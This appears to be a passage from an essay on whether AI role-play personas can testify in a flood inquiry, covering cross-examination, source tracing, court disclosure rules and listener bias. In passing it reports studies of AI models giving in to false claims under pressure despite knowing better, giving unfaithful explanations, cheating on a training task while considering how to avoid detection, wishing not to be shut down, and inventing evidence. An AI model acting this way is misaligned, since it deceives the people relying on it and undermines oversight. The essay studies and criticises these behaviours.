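A resident who says something ambiguous can explain what she meant, but the persona had no meaning in mind, so its clarification is just a new sentence that fits the old one. Its answers may also vary with how a question is asked or how the material is labelled. WitnessSim's cooperative personas averaged 176 words in reply to open questions and 68 to high-pressure ones. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short exam answers to their writers' ages. The most accurate model did significantly worse when told that the answers came from a community-college biology final, but not when told that they came from a written survey. The size of the effect means little because the test used only three texts, but cross-examiners choose such framings on purpose.

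Counsel would learn more about the wording by comparing the persona's sentence with the notes it was based on. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that barristers can attack a witness whose evidence in court differs from a statement that a language model generated for the police. The same attack would work on the charity's persona, and counsel could make it without questioning the persona.

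Questions about motive have to go to the charity, since the persona has nothing to gain. That leaves demeanour, which is weak evidence even with people. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review of deception research found that people tell lies from truths only about 54% of the time. A persona's demeanour comes from the software. WitnessSim scores each question for pressure, starting at 0.1 and adding 0.2 for each strongly pressing phrase and 0.1 for each milder one. Pressure lowers a composure score, as do topics listed as sensitive in the persona's file. If pressure is above 0.58 while composure is below 0.38 or falling fast, the software describes the witness as rattled in its input to the model. If the witness then falters over the siren, the chairman learns only that counsel's questions were sharply worded or that the siren was listed as a sensitive topic.

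### Giving way to a confident questioner

Cross-examiners rely on leading questions, such as "The siren did sound, didn't it?" If a resident who is suing the council agrees, her concession is valuable because it hurts her case. A model has no stake in the outcome, and how often it concedes depends largely on the subject.

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight current models 200 questions, then pushed a particular answer three times in scripted messages. The models gave up easily checked facts in only 1.3% of conversations. On logic puzzles, they adopted the wrong answer more often when it was harder to refute. The rate was 6% when one clue was enough to refute it and 48% when it took 12 or 16. Most concessions on the hardest puzzles came from models that could not solve them in the first place. When the researchers let two of the models reason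 at length, neither gave way on any puzzle.

A persona cannot work out by reasoning whether the siren sounded. The experiment's closest equivalent is a set of questions about quantities that nobody has measured. On these, Claude Sonnet 5 never asserted the figure the questioner was pushing, while Gemini 3 Flash did so 36% of the time. Whether the charity's persona resists this pressure may therefore depend mostly on which company's model the charity chose and how strictly its instructions require it to stay in character.

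*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) put models under more pressure than three scripted challenges would. A model played a stubborn, mistaken user who fitted each new argument to the last reply, for up to 25 turns. Four commercial models each answered 100 questions containing a false assumption, and each at first corrected at least 92. Within five turns they had endorsed the assumption on 25% to 51% of the questions, and by the end on 65% to 97%, counting the few they got wrong at the start. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars electromagnetically, then agreed on the twelfth turn that the lights weigh them. Its private reasoning described this as a lie and included a plan to correct it, but the reply contained no correction. The researchers could read the reasoning of three of the models, and it still contained the correct fact in 50% to 83% of the cases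 where those models gave in. The models had no persona, so the result applies directly to a chatbot that a committee questions as itself.

The two experiments gave different results on emotional appeals. In Yang and colleagues' scripted experiment, emotional framing had no effect beyond that of plain repetition. Tang and colleagues found that the model's position weakened on 44% of the turns that used an emotional appeal, compared with 20% to 26% for other tactics. The scripted experiment is better evidence about cause because Yang and colleagues fixed the framing in advance. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering.

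According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a challenge can lead a model to correct a mistake, rather than just give in, if it is allowed to write enough before it answers. Listeners can also misread the reply. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that people sometimes mistook a model's objection for agreement or a neutral answer.

Personas also fail to challenge things that a real person would. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, March 2026) simulated US Supreme Court justices questioning lawyers in 62 real cases. To test whether the simulated justices would object, the researchers rewrote the lawyer's last speech so that the lawyer breached courtroom decorum, made political remarks that clashed with the justice's known views, or gave up the case and argued for the other side. Even the best simulators objected to fewer than 40% of the breaches of decorum and fewer than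 10% of the other two provocations.

Some simulated justices let a lawyer change sides without comment, and neither poor reasoning nor an unconvincing manner explains this. The best simulators caught more than 80% of the planted errors in seven of ten kinds of faulty argument. When human annotators compared replies in pairs, four simulators won a larger share of their comparisons than the real justices did, perhaps partly because real justices spend some turns on procedure. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may object more. Still, a persona that misses a lawyer's change of sides might also fail to object when counsel misstates the persona's own evidence.

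WitnessSim's personas were much firmer than the justices. When questioners pressed 300 cooperative witnesses to accept personal blame, 297 stopped short of a full admission. None accepted a whole chain of five increasingly accusatory premises. WitnessSim sets how cooperative and rigid each type of witness is, so the difference suggests that firmness is partly a design choice. The charity and the council could each probably build a resident who holds firm or gives way, as suits its case.

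Lawyers may not notice the difference between a simulated witness and a real one. Two practising lawyers compared WitnessSim's testimony with real testimony without knowing which was which, and each picked the simulated version as more plausible slightly more often than the real one. A third, who had worked on deposition simulators, picked the real testimony in 45 of 50 cases and called the other five ties.

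### Asking the model to explain itself

Counsel would naturally ask next, "How do you know?" In character, the persona will answer something like "I was awake." Counsel might instead ask the model to drop the character and identify the interview note that led to its answer. A committee member could ask a chatbot for its reasons in the same way.

When a model is asked to explain an answer, its explanation may have little to do with how it reached that answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that the model produces the explanation in a separate computation after the answer, and nothing guarantees that this computation draws on what led to the answer. It may work out a plausible reason from the answer alone. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the research, describes experiments in which reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changed the models' answers, but the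 models gave logical-sounding reasons that hid the real cause. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where models denied seeing a hint that they had demonstrably used.

Candour does not indicate accuracy either. When Lee revealed the authors' true ages, 68 of one model's 114 explanations identified its own stereotyping. The same model was the least accurate of the six and the most confident when it had no information about where the texts came from. For five of the six models, stated confidence did not rise with accuracy, so counsel would gain little by asking a model how sure it is.

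Conversation alone cannot distinguish introspection from invention, so Anthropic's researchers tested self-knowledge more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. They planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. Models sometimes noticed and named the concept. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic study reveals AIs can’t reliably explain their own thoughts*, puts the rate at 20% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models in the study. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even successful detection shows self-monitoring. Four open models often reported tampering when the researchers had only influenced them through the prompt, which suggests that the models had detected something odd without knowing what it was.

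Other results are more encouraging. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which changes to a text would reverse their own decisions, and larger models were more often right. But one prompting method made the models' explanations closer to human reasons and less faithful. Training may also help. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), the explanations of models trained to explain themselves tracked their behaviour as it changed, even though the training examples stayed the same.

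*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also reviews research which found that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. The reasoning of an expert persona that has to calculate the depth of the water is therefore more likely to be faithful than that of a resident persona, which can write "no siren sounded" without any reasoning.

A developer may be able to examine a model's internal activity instead of questioning it. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes training Claude to put its internal activity into words. In one case, a model had cheated on a training task, and the method showed that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that such a report can identify information involved in a decision without showing how it affected the outcome. People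 also have trouble explaining their decisions. In one experiment, participants chose a face, failed to notice when the researchers swapped it for another, and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. The researchers could tell that these explanations were false only because they had recorded the original choice.

### Substitutes for questioning the persona

As one of several substitutes for cross-examination, an inquiry can test a model's stated reason for an answer without assuming that it is true. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, describes changing the factor that the model identified as decisive and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

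| Substitute | Danger it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the persona many times | Wording that varies by chance, and a sponsor who picked a favourable run (sincerity) | Any error that every run repeats |
| Change one fact in the instructions | Whether the answer depends on any source, the nearest equivalent to perception | Whether the source is right |
| Question a rival model | Wording peculiar to one model | Errors that models share, and the sponsor's motives |
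| Give the opponent the same access | Slanted instructions and missing material (wording, sincerity) | What residents perceived and remember |
| Cross-examine the sponsor | Motive, selection and editing (sincerity, wording) | What residents perceived and remember |

Nothing in the table tests the perception or memory of the people whose accounts the notes record. If the resident who reported silence was in a cellar, and the interviewer didn't write that down, no test of the model will reveal it, so someone has to ask her.

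A rival model is most useful when it disagrees, because disagreement shows that the answer depends on the choice of model. Agreement is less useful. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 models answer surveys in place of real people. On its similarity scale, the models matched one another at 0.73 on average, and the typical model matched the humans at 0.71. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give little reason to treat a second model as an independent witness. Averaging all 37 produced a worse match to the humans than any single model did.

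If the council gets the same access as the charity, it can cherry-pick too. Suppose 2% of runs produce an answer in which the persona slept through the whole flood. With 100 runs, the council has an 87% chance of getting at least one such answer to read out. The two sides should agree on the questions and the number of runs in advance, and report every answer. They also need the model version the charity used.

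Questioning the charity's director is probably the most productive substitute, and the only one that is cross-examination in the ordinary sense. Counsel can ask who wrote the instructions, how many versions the charity tried and which interviews it left out. The director may have to admit that two of the thirty residents said they heard a siren, which the persona's answers would not include if the charity had removed those interviews from its file.

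### One hundred answers about the siren

Suppose neither the charity's notes nor its press folder mentions the siren. Counsel to the inquiry writes a page in the style of a council log, stating that the siren sounded at ten past one and ran for four minutes. She records that she made up the page for a test. She then asks the persona "Did the siren sound that night?" in 100 fresh sessions, 50 with the page among its materials and 50 without.

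| "No siren" without the page | "No siren" with the page | Likeliest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | The model ignores the page and tells the usual disaster story |
| 35 of 50 | 2 of 50 | It tells the usual story until a document contradicts it, then follows the document |
| 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | Something fixes the answer, perhaps a line in the instructions |
| 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 | Any mention of a siren prompts a story about one that failed |
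| 0 of 50 (nearly always "I don't know") | 0 of 50 (nearly always "It sounded") | It reports what is in its materials and admits when they are silent |

If counsel sees the first pattern, she has good reason to stop asking the persona about the siren. After the second she would turn to the documents, and after the third to the charity's director. To check the fourth, she could substitute a page about a routine siren test held the month before and see whether "no siren" rises again. The fifth is the best behaviour she could hope for, and would make the persona a reasonable tool for searching the charity's files.

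When a persona answers "no siren" about 70% of the time, the two halves can easily differ by up to nine answers by chance, so she shouldn't treat 35 such answers in one half and 30 in the other as a real difference. She has to read the answers as well as count them, because "I didn't hear one" is compatible with a siren that sounded while the resident slept.

None of the five patterns is evidence about the real siren. Counsel invented the page, and the persona would have reacted to it the same way whether or not the siren had sounded, so the likelihood ratio is still 1.

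Another 50 runs would test whether the persona is following the document or the questioner. In these runs, counsel leaves out the page and simply tells the persona that the siren sounded. If "no siren" answers again drop from 35 to about 2, the persona abandons its account for anyone who speaks firmly, and its response to the page looks less like respect for evidence.

### Testing the system and questioning the witness

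Defenders of model testimony can fairly say that no human witness could be questioned under such controlled conditions. A resident who is asked the same question a third time remembers her earlier answers and is probably annoyed. Counsel can't make her forget the log once she has read it, or find out what she would have said if she had never talked to her neighbours. Yang and colleagues graded more than 100,000 replies to a controlled set of questions and challenges, and no court has ever examined a witness on that scale.

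The usual objection that these tests assess the system rather than the testimony hardly applies to a persona panel, because the panel's total is the output of a method. The inquiry would learn more about the method's errors from thousands of test questions with known answers than from an afternoon questioning the charity's statistician, although it would still need the statistician to explain which tests the charity ran.

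The reply is right about the siren. Tests can show that the persona's statement is worthless, but passing them all adds no value to it, because the persona still only reports what is in its file. Questioning a resident can add to the file. When counsel asks why she was awake at one in the morning, she may say that a boy from the bakery was banging on doors, which gives the inquiry a new witness who was out in the street. The persona might invent the same answer, and the inquiry could spend a day looking for the boy.

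## Can its claims be traced to a source?

Counsel can ask the charity which of its documents mentions the boy from the bakery before anyone goes looking for him. She could ask the same about the back bedroom. Both questions are about provenance, a claim's traceable history from an original source to the hearing.

If the charity checks 100 specific details from the persona's answers and finds 60 in its interview notes or press folder, the chairman could treat any new detail as having a 60% chance of a real source. But he has no reason to rely on that average when somebody can look up the boy in a few minutes.

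### From training text to the hearing

The developer first trains the model on trillions of words. Each document changes billions of internal numbers very slightly, and the final numbers contain no record of which documents changed them. If the boy comes from a novel, the link to that novel is lost at this stage. A developer can keep the training text, and a few publish theirs, but most commercial developers do not.

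The developer then trains the model further, using examples of good answers and ratings of the model's own answers. Outsiders rarely see this material. This training affects manner more obviously than facts, but a model that has learned to give satisfying answers may answer that a boy woke the persona when "I don't know what woke me" would have been closer to the notes.

The sponsor can record nearly everything that happens after that. The charity can keep each draft of its instruction, although the service that runs the model may add instructions that the charity never sees. Many personas also use retrieval. The software cuts the sponsor's documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question the same way, then gives the model the question and the passages with the closest numbers. A log can prove that the model received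 notes 4, 17 and 22, but not that the boy came from note 17.

Chance also affects the wording. The finished sentence doesn't show which other words the model might have chosen, but some services let the sponsor record the probability of each. If "a boy" had a probability of 40% and "my neighbour" 35%, counsel would know that a slightly different random draw would have sent her looking for a neighbour.

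Finally, the charity edits the model's output. If it shortens "I think it was a boy, maybe from the bakery" to "a boy from the bakery", it removes two expressions of doubt, which readers can find only in a saved copy of the original output.

### Ask Amina and Ask Abdalla

The United Nations University built two personas in 2025 and published enough about them for outsiders to try to trace their claims to sources. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) presents Ask Amina, a fictional refugee in the Metche camp in Chad, and Ask Abdalla, a fictional commander in the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting in Sudan. Eduardo Albrecht, a senior fellow at the university's Centre for Policy Research, made them with a former Médecins Sans Frontières worker, an art director and students from three New York universities and colleges.

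Both personas speak through HeyGen video avatars, which run on OpenAI's language models and retrieve passages from a separate collection of documents for each persona. Software from another company, Novapersonas, chose and organised the documents. Albrecht calls this software an "anthropologist agent". It gathered several dozen surveys, reports and articles about refugees and combatants, and a similar number of cultural items, including folklore, religious texts, local news, social media posts and discussions among Sudanese people abroad. A sentence that begins with "I" could therefore draw on a survey of refugees, a folk tale, a social media post or nothing in the collection.

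Albrecht tested Amina with 20 questions from four surveys that the team had kept out of the collection. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common answer among the real respondents, and Amina got 16 right (80%). But Amina got only eight of the 12 yes-or-no questions right, while a program that always answered "yes" would have got ten.

Some of the marking was also generous. On a question about the biggest challenge facing children in the camp, "lack of access to education" was marked correct because 83% of children had no school to go to, but that figure doesn't show whether schooling was a bigger problem than food or medicine. Some of Amina's errors, however, may be due to flaws in the test. Three of the four wrong answers were to the seven questions drawn from surveys published in 2021, two years before the start of the war that Amina has supposedly fled. Albrecht describes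 the test as a preliminary pilot and warns that Amina may answer the same question differently on another occasion.

Amina's answers are also hard to trace. When asked whether most refugees in the camp were women and children, the persona answered "nearly 90 per cent". The survey's figure was 90%, but the team had kept that survey out of the collection, so the number may have come from another report or from OpenAI's training text. According to a note in the paper, nobody can know what the training text contains, because commercial providers don't fully disclose it. Yet Albrecht (2025), in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*, a post on the university's blog, describes the test questions as "not included in her training data". This may be true of the documents the team supplied, but the team could not have known whether it was true of OpenAI's training text.

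Other features of the answers clearly don't come from refugees. All 20 end with an offer to say more, such as "feel free to ask!", which is how chatbots tend to finish. Amina and Abdalla both say "ya" and "mhmm", although one is meant to be a displaced mother and the other a militia commander. These habits probably come from the later training or the instructions, and the paper doesn't include the instructions.

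404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* quotes Amina, an AI persona, telling a reporter that she fled "my hometown of Al Junaynah" in June 2023. Many real people fled that city then, so the sentence would be true if one of them said it. But to learn which road someone took and who else was on it, a reporter would have to find one of those people.

The team did not compare the Abdalla persona with real data. In a simulated negotiation over aid convoys, the persona insists on military escorts and, in its next reply, accepts monitoring by community representatives "without military involvement". Albrecht considers this mixture of resistance and conditional cooperation typical of armed groups, but the paper does not compare it with any real negotiation. A mediator who practised on Abdalla might expect a real commander to concede as easily.

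The paper concludes that personas can represent real people accurately and may be better than no data where surveys are impossible. One use it suggests for Amina is making a quick case to donors about who needs aid most, which would be role-play testimony. As technical safeguards, it recommends that a persona, on request, identify the documents behind an answer, including why the data was originally collected, and set out the steps from the data to the answer. These are good requirements, but none of Amina's 20 published answers identifies a document.

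Albrecht also recommends starting with small pilots, connecting personas to existing forecasting tools, and giving the communities they portray the power to approve or change them. Refugee-led organisations from Darfur, for example, should review and approve Amina.

When the university presented the personas at a workshop in May 2025, aid workers, mediators and development experts objected strongly. According to Albrecht's post, participants pointed out that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life". Some feared that the personas would "sanitize or downplay real human suffering" or distance decision-makers from the people affected. The post does not identify any of these critics as refugees. Their main complaint is that the personas speak for refugees, but hearing from refugees directly also has a practical advantage, because an aid worker who doubts a refugee's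 account can ask her how she knows.

### Searching the training text

Tracing an answer to training text is difficult even when the developer publishes the text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its models and their training text. Within seconds, the tool searches trillions of tokens for passages that match part of an answer word for word. It could show that a persona had copied a survivor's memoir. But for a short sentence like "no siren sounded", it might return many documents, none about the flood in question. The researchers also caution that a match does not prove that the document caused the answer.

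Other methods try to measure cause directly. The influence of a document d on an answer a is the difference that leaving out d would have made:

influence = log P(a | trained on everything) − log P(a | trained on everything except d)

Nobody can retrain a large model once for each document, so researchers estimate a document's effect by calculating how training on it would shift the model's internal numbers and how that shift would change the probability of the answer.

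*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied an estimate of this kind to a model with 8 billion parameters and training text of more than 160 billion tokens. The documents with the most influence on a factual answer often did not state the fact, and an ordinary keyword search was better at finding documents that did. This is awkward for a court, which wants one document that both supports the claim and explains why the model made it.

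When a model plays a role, tracing the influence of its training data may identify a genre more easily than a particular source. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), by Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic, examined a case in which a model playing an AI assistant expressed a wish not to be shut down. The most influential training passages included science fiction about a computer facing the same fate. Influence was spread over a great many passages, so no short list of documents explained an answer.

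If the charity's model were open to such a search, counsel might learn that the claim "no siren sounded" was influenced more by disaster novels than by inquiry reports, which would be a good reason to distrust the persona.

### Citations to retrieved documents

The charity's own documents are easier to search, and the persona can cite them. A citation fails if the passage doesn't support the sentence, or if the model would have written the same sentence without it.

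Unsupported citations were common in 2024 and 2025. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Kevin Wu and colleagues found that sources did not support about 30% of the individual statements in GPT-4o's medical answers, even when it could search the web. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools, which retrieve real cases and statutes, and found that they gave false or wrongly sourced answers to 17% to 33% of queries. Newer systems probably do better, and a persona with thirty interviews to search has an easier task than a tool that covers all of American law, but somebody still has to open the cited note and read it.

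A citation can also be correct even if the model did not base the sentence on the cited source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat and colleagues, 2025) estimated that up to 57% of the citations in its experiments did not reflect reliance on the source. A model may write what it would have written anyway and then attach a passage that happens to agree. Counsel can still use such a citation. If note 17 does describe the boy, they can call the resident who mentioned him, whatever led the model to write the sentence.

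Tracing claims to a source matters more when a sponsor wants credit for the persona's general reliability. Counsel can then remove passages and run the persona again. Suppose the boy appears in 60 runs out of 100 when the persona has all the notes. If he appears in only 2 out of 100 without note 17, the persona evidently depends on that note. If he still appears in 58, the model may be inventing him, or another note may mention him too. Counsel would have to remove every note that mentions him before drawing a conclusion, so she needs the whole collection, not only the passages the persona cites.

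### Invented claims in real proceedings

In 2023, a group of Australian accounting academics used claims from Google's chatbot Bard in a submission to a Senate inquiry into consulting firms. The submission accused KPMG of involvement in a wage scandal at 7-Eleven and of auditing the Commonwealth Bank during another scandal, although KPMG had never audited the bank. It also included a claim that the liquidators of Probuild, a collapsed builder, were suing Deloitte over its audit, but Deloitte had never audited Probuild. One of the academics, James Guthrie, accepted responsibility for using Bard, and the group apologised.

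The senators knew who had sent the submission but could not tell that a chatbot had supplied some of the allegations, so the professors' names gave those allegations credibility. The submission named the firms and described events they could check against their own records, so they noticed the errors. A composite persona's claim that "the council ignored us for years" gives the council much less to check.

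Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reports that a defence lawyer in New Mexico filed an appeal brief that, in the words of the state's Supreme Court, "contained false testimony from wholly fabricated witnesses". The court fined him and held him in contempt for failing to verify the brief. Anyone could have checked the brief against the trial record, but an inquiry into a flood has no such record of what residents saw until it hears from them.

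Sometimes the finished document doesn't show what caused an error, and only the sponsor's conversation with the model can explain it. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford expert on misinformation, submitted a declaration citing nonexistent articles to a federal court in Minnesota, which excluded it. In an account quoted in AlterNet's *Misinformation expert used AI to draft testimony containing misinformation about AI*, he said he had pasted a draft into GPT-4o with a note to himself to add a citation later, and the model had apparently treated the note as a command.

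The conversation can also reveal what the expert wanted the model to conclude. 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* describes a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion in Houston that killed three people. The manufacturer 3M had hired an engineer, Josh Autenrieth, to write an independent report. According to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026), a lawyer for the other side noticed a five-page document that looked AI-generated. Autenrieth's deposition stopped for three hours while he collected 350 pages of ChatGPT logs. In one prompt, he asked ChatGPT for an exceptional expert report and told it to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". In another, he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked what he was looking at.

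The report ran to 30 pages and cost $90,000. A reader might have found weak arguments in it, but could not have learned from it that the engineer had specified the conclusion in advance. The flood charity could specify a conclusion in its instruction in the same way.

Missing records can weaken testimony nearly as much as bad ones. AICPA & CIMA's *Expert witness used Copilot to cross-check calculations, irking judge* (2025) describes a New York trust dispute in which an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check an estimate of damages. The judge put a similar question to Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different figures, between about $948,000 and $951,000. The expert's inability to recall what he had asked or identify the sources Copilot had used mattered more than these small differences.

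### What courts ask people to disclose

In October 2026, a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, published its final report on AI in court documents. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports the proposal that people who testify to facts declare that no AI tool "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements, so that the evidence stays in their own words. The council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), had already exempted transcription and spell-checking.

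Experts could still use AI, but they would have to declare any use that generated or influenced the substance of a report, with enough information for others to scrutinise it, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The working group rejected a general duty on lawyers to declare AI use in their own arguments. Its proposals still need the rule committee's approval.

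Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports concern that the word "influenced" could cover even routine preparation and research. The concern is realistic, because AI can affect evidence before a witness writes anything down. *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* (So, 2026) describes a trial that stopped after it emerged that the complainant had prepared with AI-generated documents.

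Under this proposal, a sponsor could not honestly offer the flood persona's words as a witness statement, because a model generated all of them. But the charity's director could write a statement in her own words and attach the persona's answers as an exhibit. She could then make the declaration truthfully, at least if it covers only her statement.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales goes further in its practice note on generative AI, which took effect in February 2025. The note forbids using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements, or to strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence, and each document must state that it was not used in these ways. A witness needs the court's permission to use generative AI for an exhibit, which is available only in exceptional cases. That rule would apply to the director's attachment. An expert also needs permission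 before using generative AI to prepare a report, and must then name the program and version, identify the parts of the report that relied on it, and normally attach a record of how it was used, including the prompts.

The English proposal is less strict. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped to lead the working group, expects an expert's declaration to cover the method and why AI was appropriate, but to cover the tool only in exceptional cases, according to *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026). That may be enough for a surveyor who used a chatbot to tidy a summary. The New South Wales approach is better for a persona, because an opponent who doesn't know the model and the prompts cannot repeat the work.

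English judges can already give less weight to evidence of this kind. In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), an independent social worker had used Copilot to help write assessments of a parent and of relatives who might care for a child. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the expert's work and could not give that work considerable weight. Discovering this late in a family case can damage the expert's reputation and leave the court to decide a child's future without a reliable assessment.

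### Reproducing the flood persona

An inquiry chairman can borrow the New South Wales rule and ask for more. For the council to run the charity's persona and test it fairly, the charity would have to hand over:

- the exact version of the model, the service that ran it, and the date of each run
- the final instruction, every earlier draft, and any instruction the service added, if the charity can obtain it
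- all thirty interview notes and the whole press folder, including anything the charity left out of the persona
- the retrieval software and its settings, with a log of the passages it supplied for each answer
- the settings that control random choice
- every question and every answer, including runs the charity did not use
- the edits between the model's output and the statement it offered, with the name of whoever made them.

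The charity can easily keep most of this if it starts on the first day, but reconstructing it a year later would be almost impossible. If residents spoke in confidence, the chairman could have the notes shown only to one expert acting for the council, who would run the tests and report without naming anybody.

Rerunning a model from a complete record may not reproduce the same words. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model the same question 1,000 times, with the settings fixed so it should always choose the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. At one point in the text, 992 of the answers gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The answers varied mainly because a server handles many users' requests together, and the size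 of the group slightly alters the arithmetic. When the researchers rewrote the software to remove this effect, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The council should therefore try to reproduce the charity's proportions, not its exact sentences. If the charity reports "no siren" in 70 runs out of 100, and the council gets anything from about 57 to 83, chance could explain the difference. If the council gets 30, something in the record is missing or wrong.

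Reproduction becomes much harder if the developer withdraws the model. Companies regularly retire old versions, and an inquiry can last longer than a model stays on sale. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (the internal numbers) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but preserving a model doesn't give the council access to it. The chairman's power to demand documents may not reach a developer abroad. A newer model given the same instruction would be a different source, so its answers could neither confirm nor refute the old one's.

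The charity can avoid this by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy, along with the software that runs it. Such a model may be less capable than the best commercial ones, but a persona that only has to report what thirty interviews contain doesn't need the most capable model. If the charity used a commercial model that the developer has since withdrawn, the council can still read the logs, but it can no longer remove a note or change the instruction to see how the answers change. The chairman should then disregard any answer that nobody can check against the interview notes.

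## Do listeners give it more weight than it deserves?

A chairman who decides to disregard a persona's answer may still be influenced by it, and views on role-play testimony differ partly over how likely that is. A body that can discount weak evidence correctly loses little by hearing the persona, but one that can't may do better to exclude the testimony even when it has some value.

The charity's panel reported majority opposition, and that report had a likelihood ratio of 1.6, which should move a chairman from even odds to about 62%. If he never hears of the panel, he stays at 50%, which is 12 points too low. If he treats the ratio as 4, he ends up at 80%, which is 18 points too high. The two errors would be equal if he treated the ratio as about 2.7, so a chairman who would use a higher ratio than that is better off not hearing the report. The persona's statement that "no siren sounded"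 has a ratio of 1, so it should get no weight.

### The test in Rule 403

American judges make a similar comparison under Rule 403. They may exclude evidence if its value is substantially outweighed by the danger of unfair prejudice, misleading the jury, confusing the issues, undue delay, wasted time or needless repetition. Because the danger must substantially outweigh the value, a judge who thinks the two are about equal should let the evidence in.

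*§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"*, a section of a book on evidence law, quotes the drafters' definition of unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis". Damaging one side's case isn't enough, or judges would have to exclude confessions. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court added that judges should consider the alternatives, because evidence is worth less if something less prejudicial proves the same point. This counts heavily against the flood persona, since the interview notes contain the same information without a face or a first-person voice.

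The rule excluding misleading evidence works best when a judge can keep the evidence from a jury. An inquiry chairman has to look at the persona's statement himself to decide whether it would mislead him.

### Artificial witnesses

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested something close to the flood persona. In each, 1,250 people in the UK read about an invented hit-and-run. A control group read nothing more. The others watched a deepfake video, just under a minute long, in which a woman said on a podcast that she had seen the driver and that he was a local politician. About half of these viewers first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false".

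People who saw the video rated the politician as guiltier than the control group did, even after the warning. Among viewers, the warning accounted for about 13% of the variation in ratings in the first experiment and 6% in the second. The second experiment also introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the unfavourable introduction together removed only about half of the effect the doctor had without a warning.

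Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, used deepfake confessions in three smaller experiments. In one video, an invented official admitted taking a bribe. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average guilt rating in the second experiment was 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 after a warning about that particular video. It was −0.29 for people who saw a version with noise over the incriminating words. Across the three experiments, 45% to 54% of people who were warned and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to judge the person guilty.

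Some of this may come from the set-up, since Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that people judging a fictional man may have treated the video as part of the story. None of these experiments put an openly labelled persona before a court, committee or inquiry, where the effect could be larger or smaller. A charity would label the resident as artificial but not the testimony as probably false, so its label might protect listeners less than these warnings did. But a chairman will usually have other evidence, which the viewers mostly lacked.

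### Jurors, judges and officials

Research suggests that computer animations can help or mislead jurors. In 1997 the psychologists Saul Kassin and Meghan Dunn showed mock jurors a trial about whether a man had fallen from a building or jumped. A neutral animation made their judgments more consistent with the physical evidence, but an animation of one side's theory led them to judgments that contradicted that evidence.

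An expert persona has no face, but it explains things fluently. *The Message or the Messenger*, a mock-jury study, found that each extra point of satisfaction with an expert's explanation was associated with 1.88 times the odds of a verdict in line with the testimony, equivalent to raising the chance of that verdict from 50% to about 65%. Whether the expert had a doctorate made no significant difference. Jurors may have been satisfied because they already agreed, so the figure doesn't prove that good explanations change verdicts. Still, jurors may give a simulated hydrologist's fluent testimony nearly as much weight as they would if it had a degree.

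Legal training does not fully protect judges from being swayed by sympathy. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A sympathetic but legally irrelevant portrait of the defendant influenced the judges, though not GPT-4o or the students who took the same test. The Arizona judge who praised the Pelkey video was therefore not unusual in responding to a sympathetic figure.

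But emotional testimony doesn't always change outcomes. In *Balancing Emotional Scales*, Kahhale, Hackel and Zaki analysed 918,152 sentencing records and found that the introduction of victim impact statements did not change sentences for violent crimes. Some statements may have raised sentences while others lowered them, leaving the average unchanged, but the finding counts against the idea that judges simply follow their feelings.

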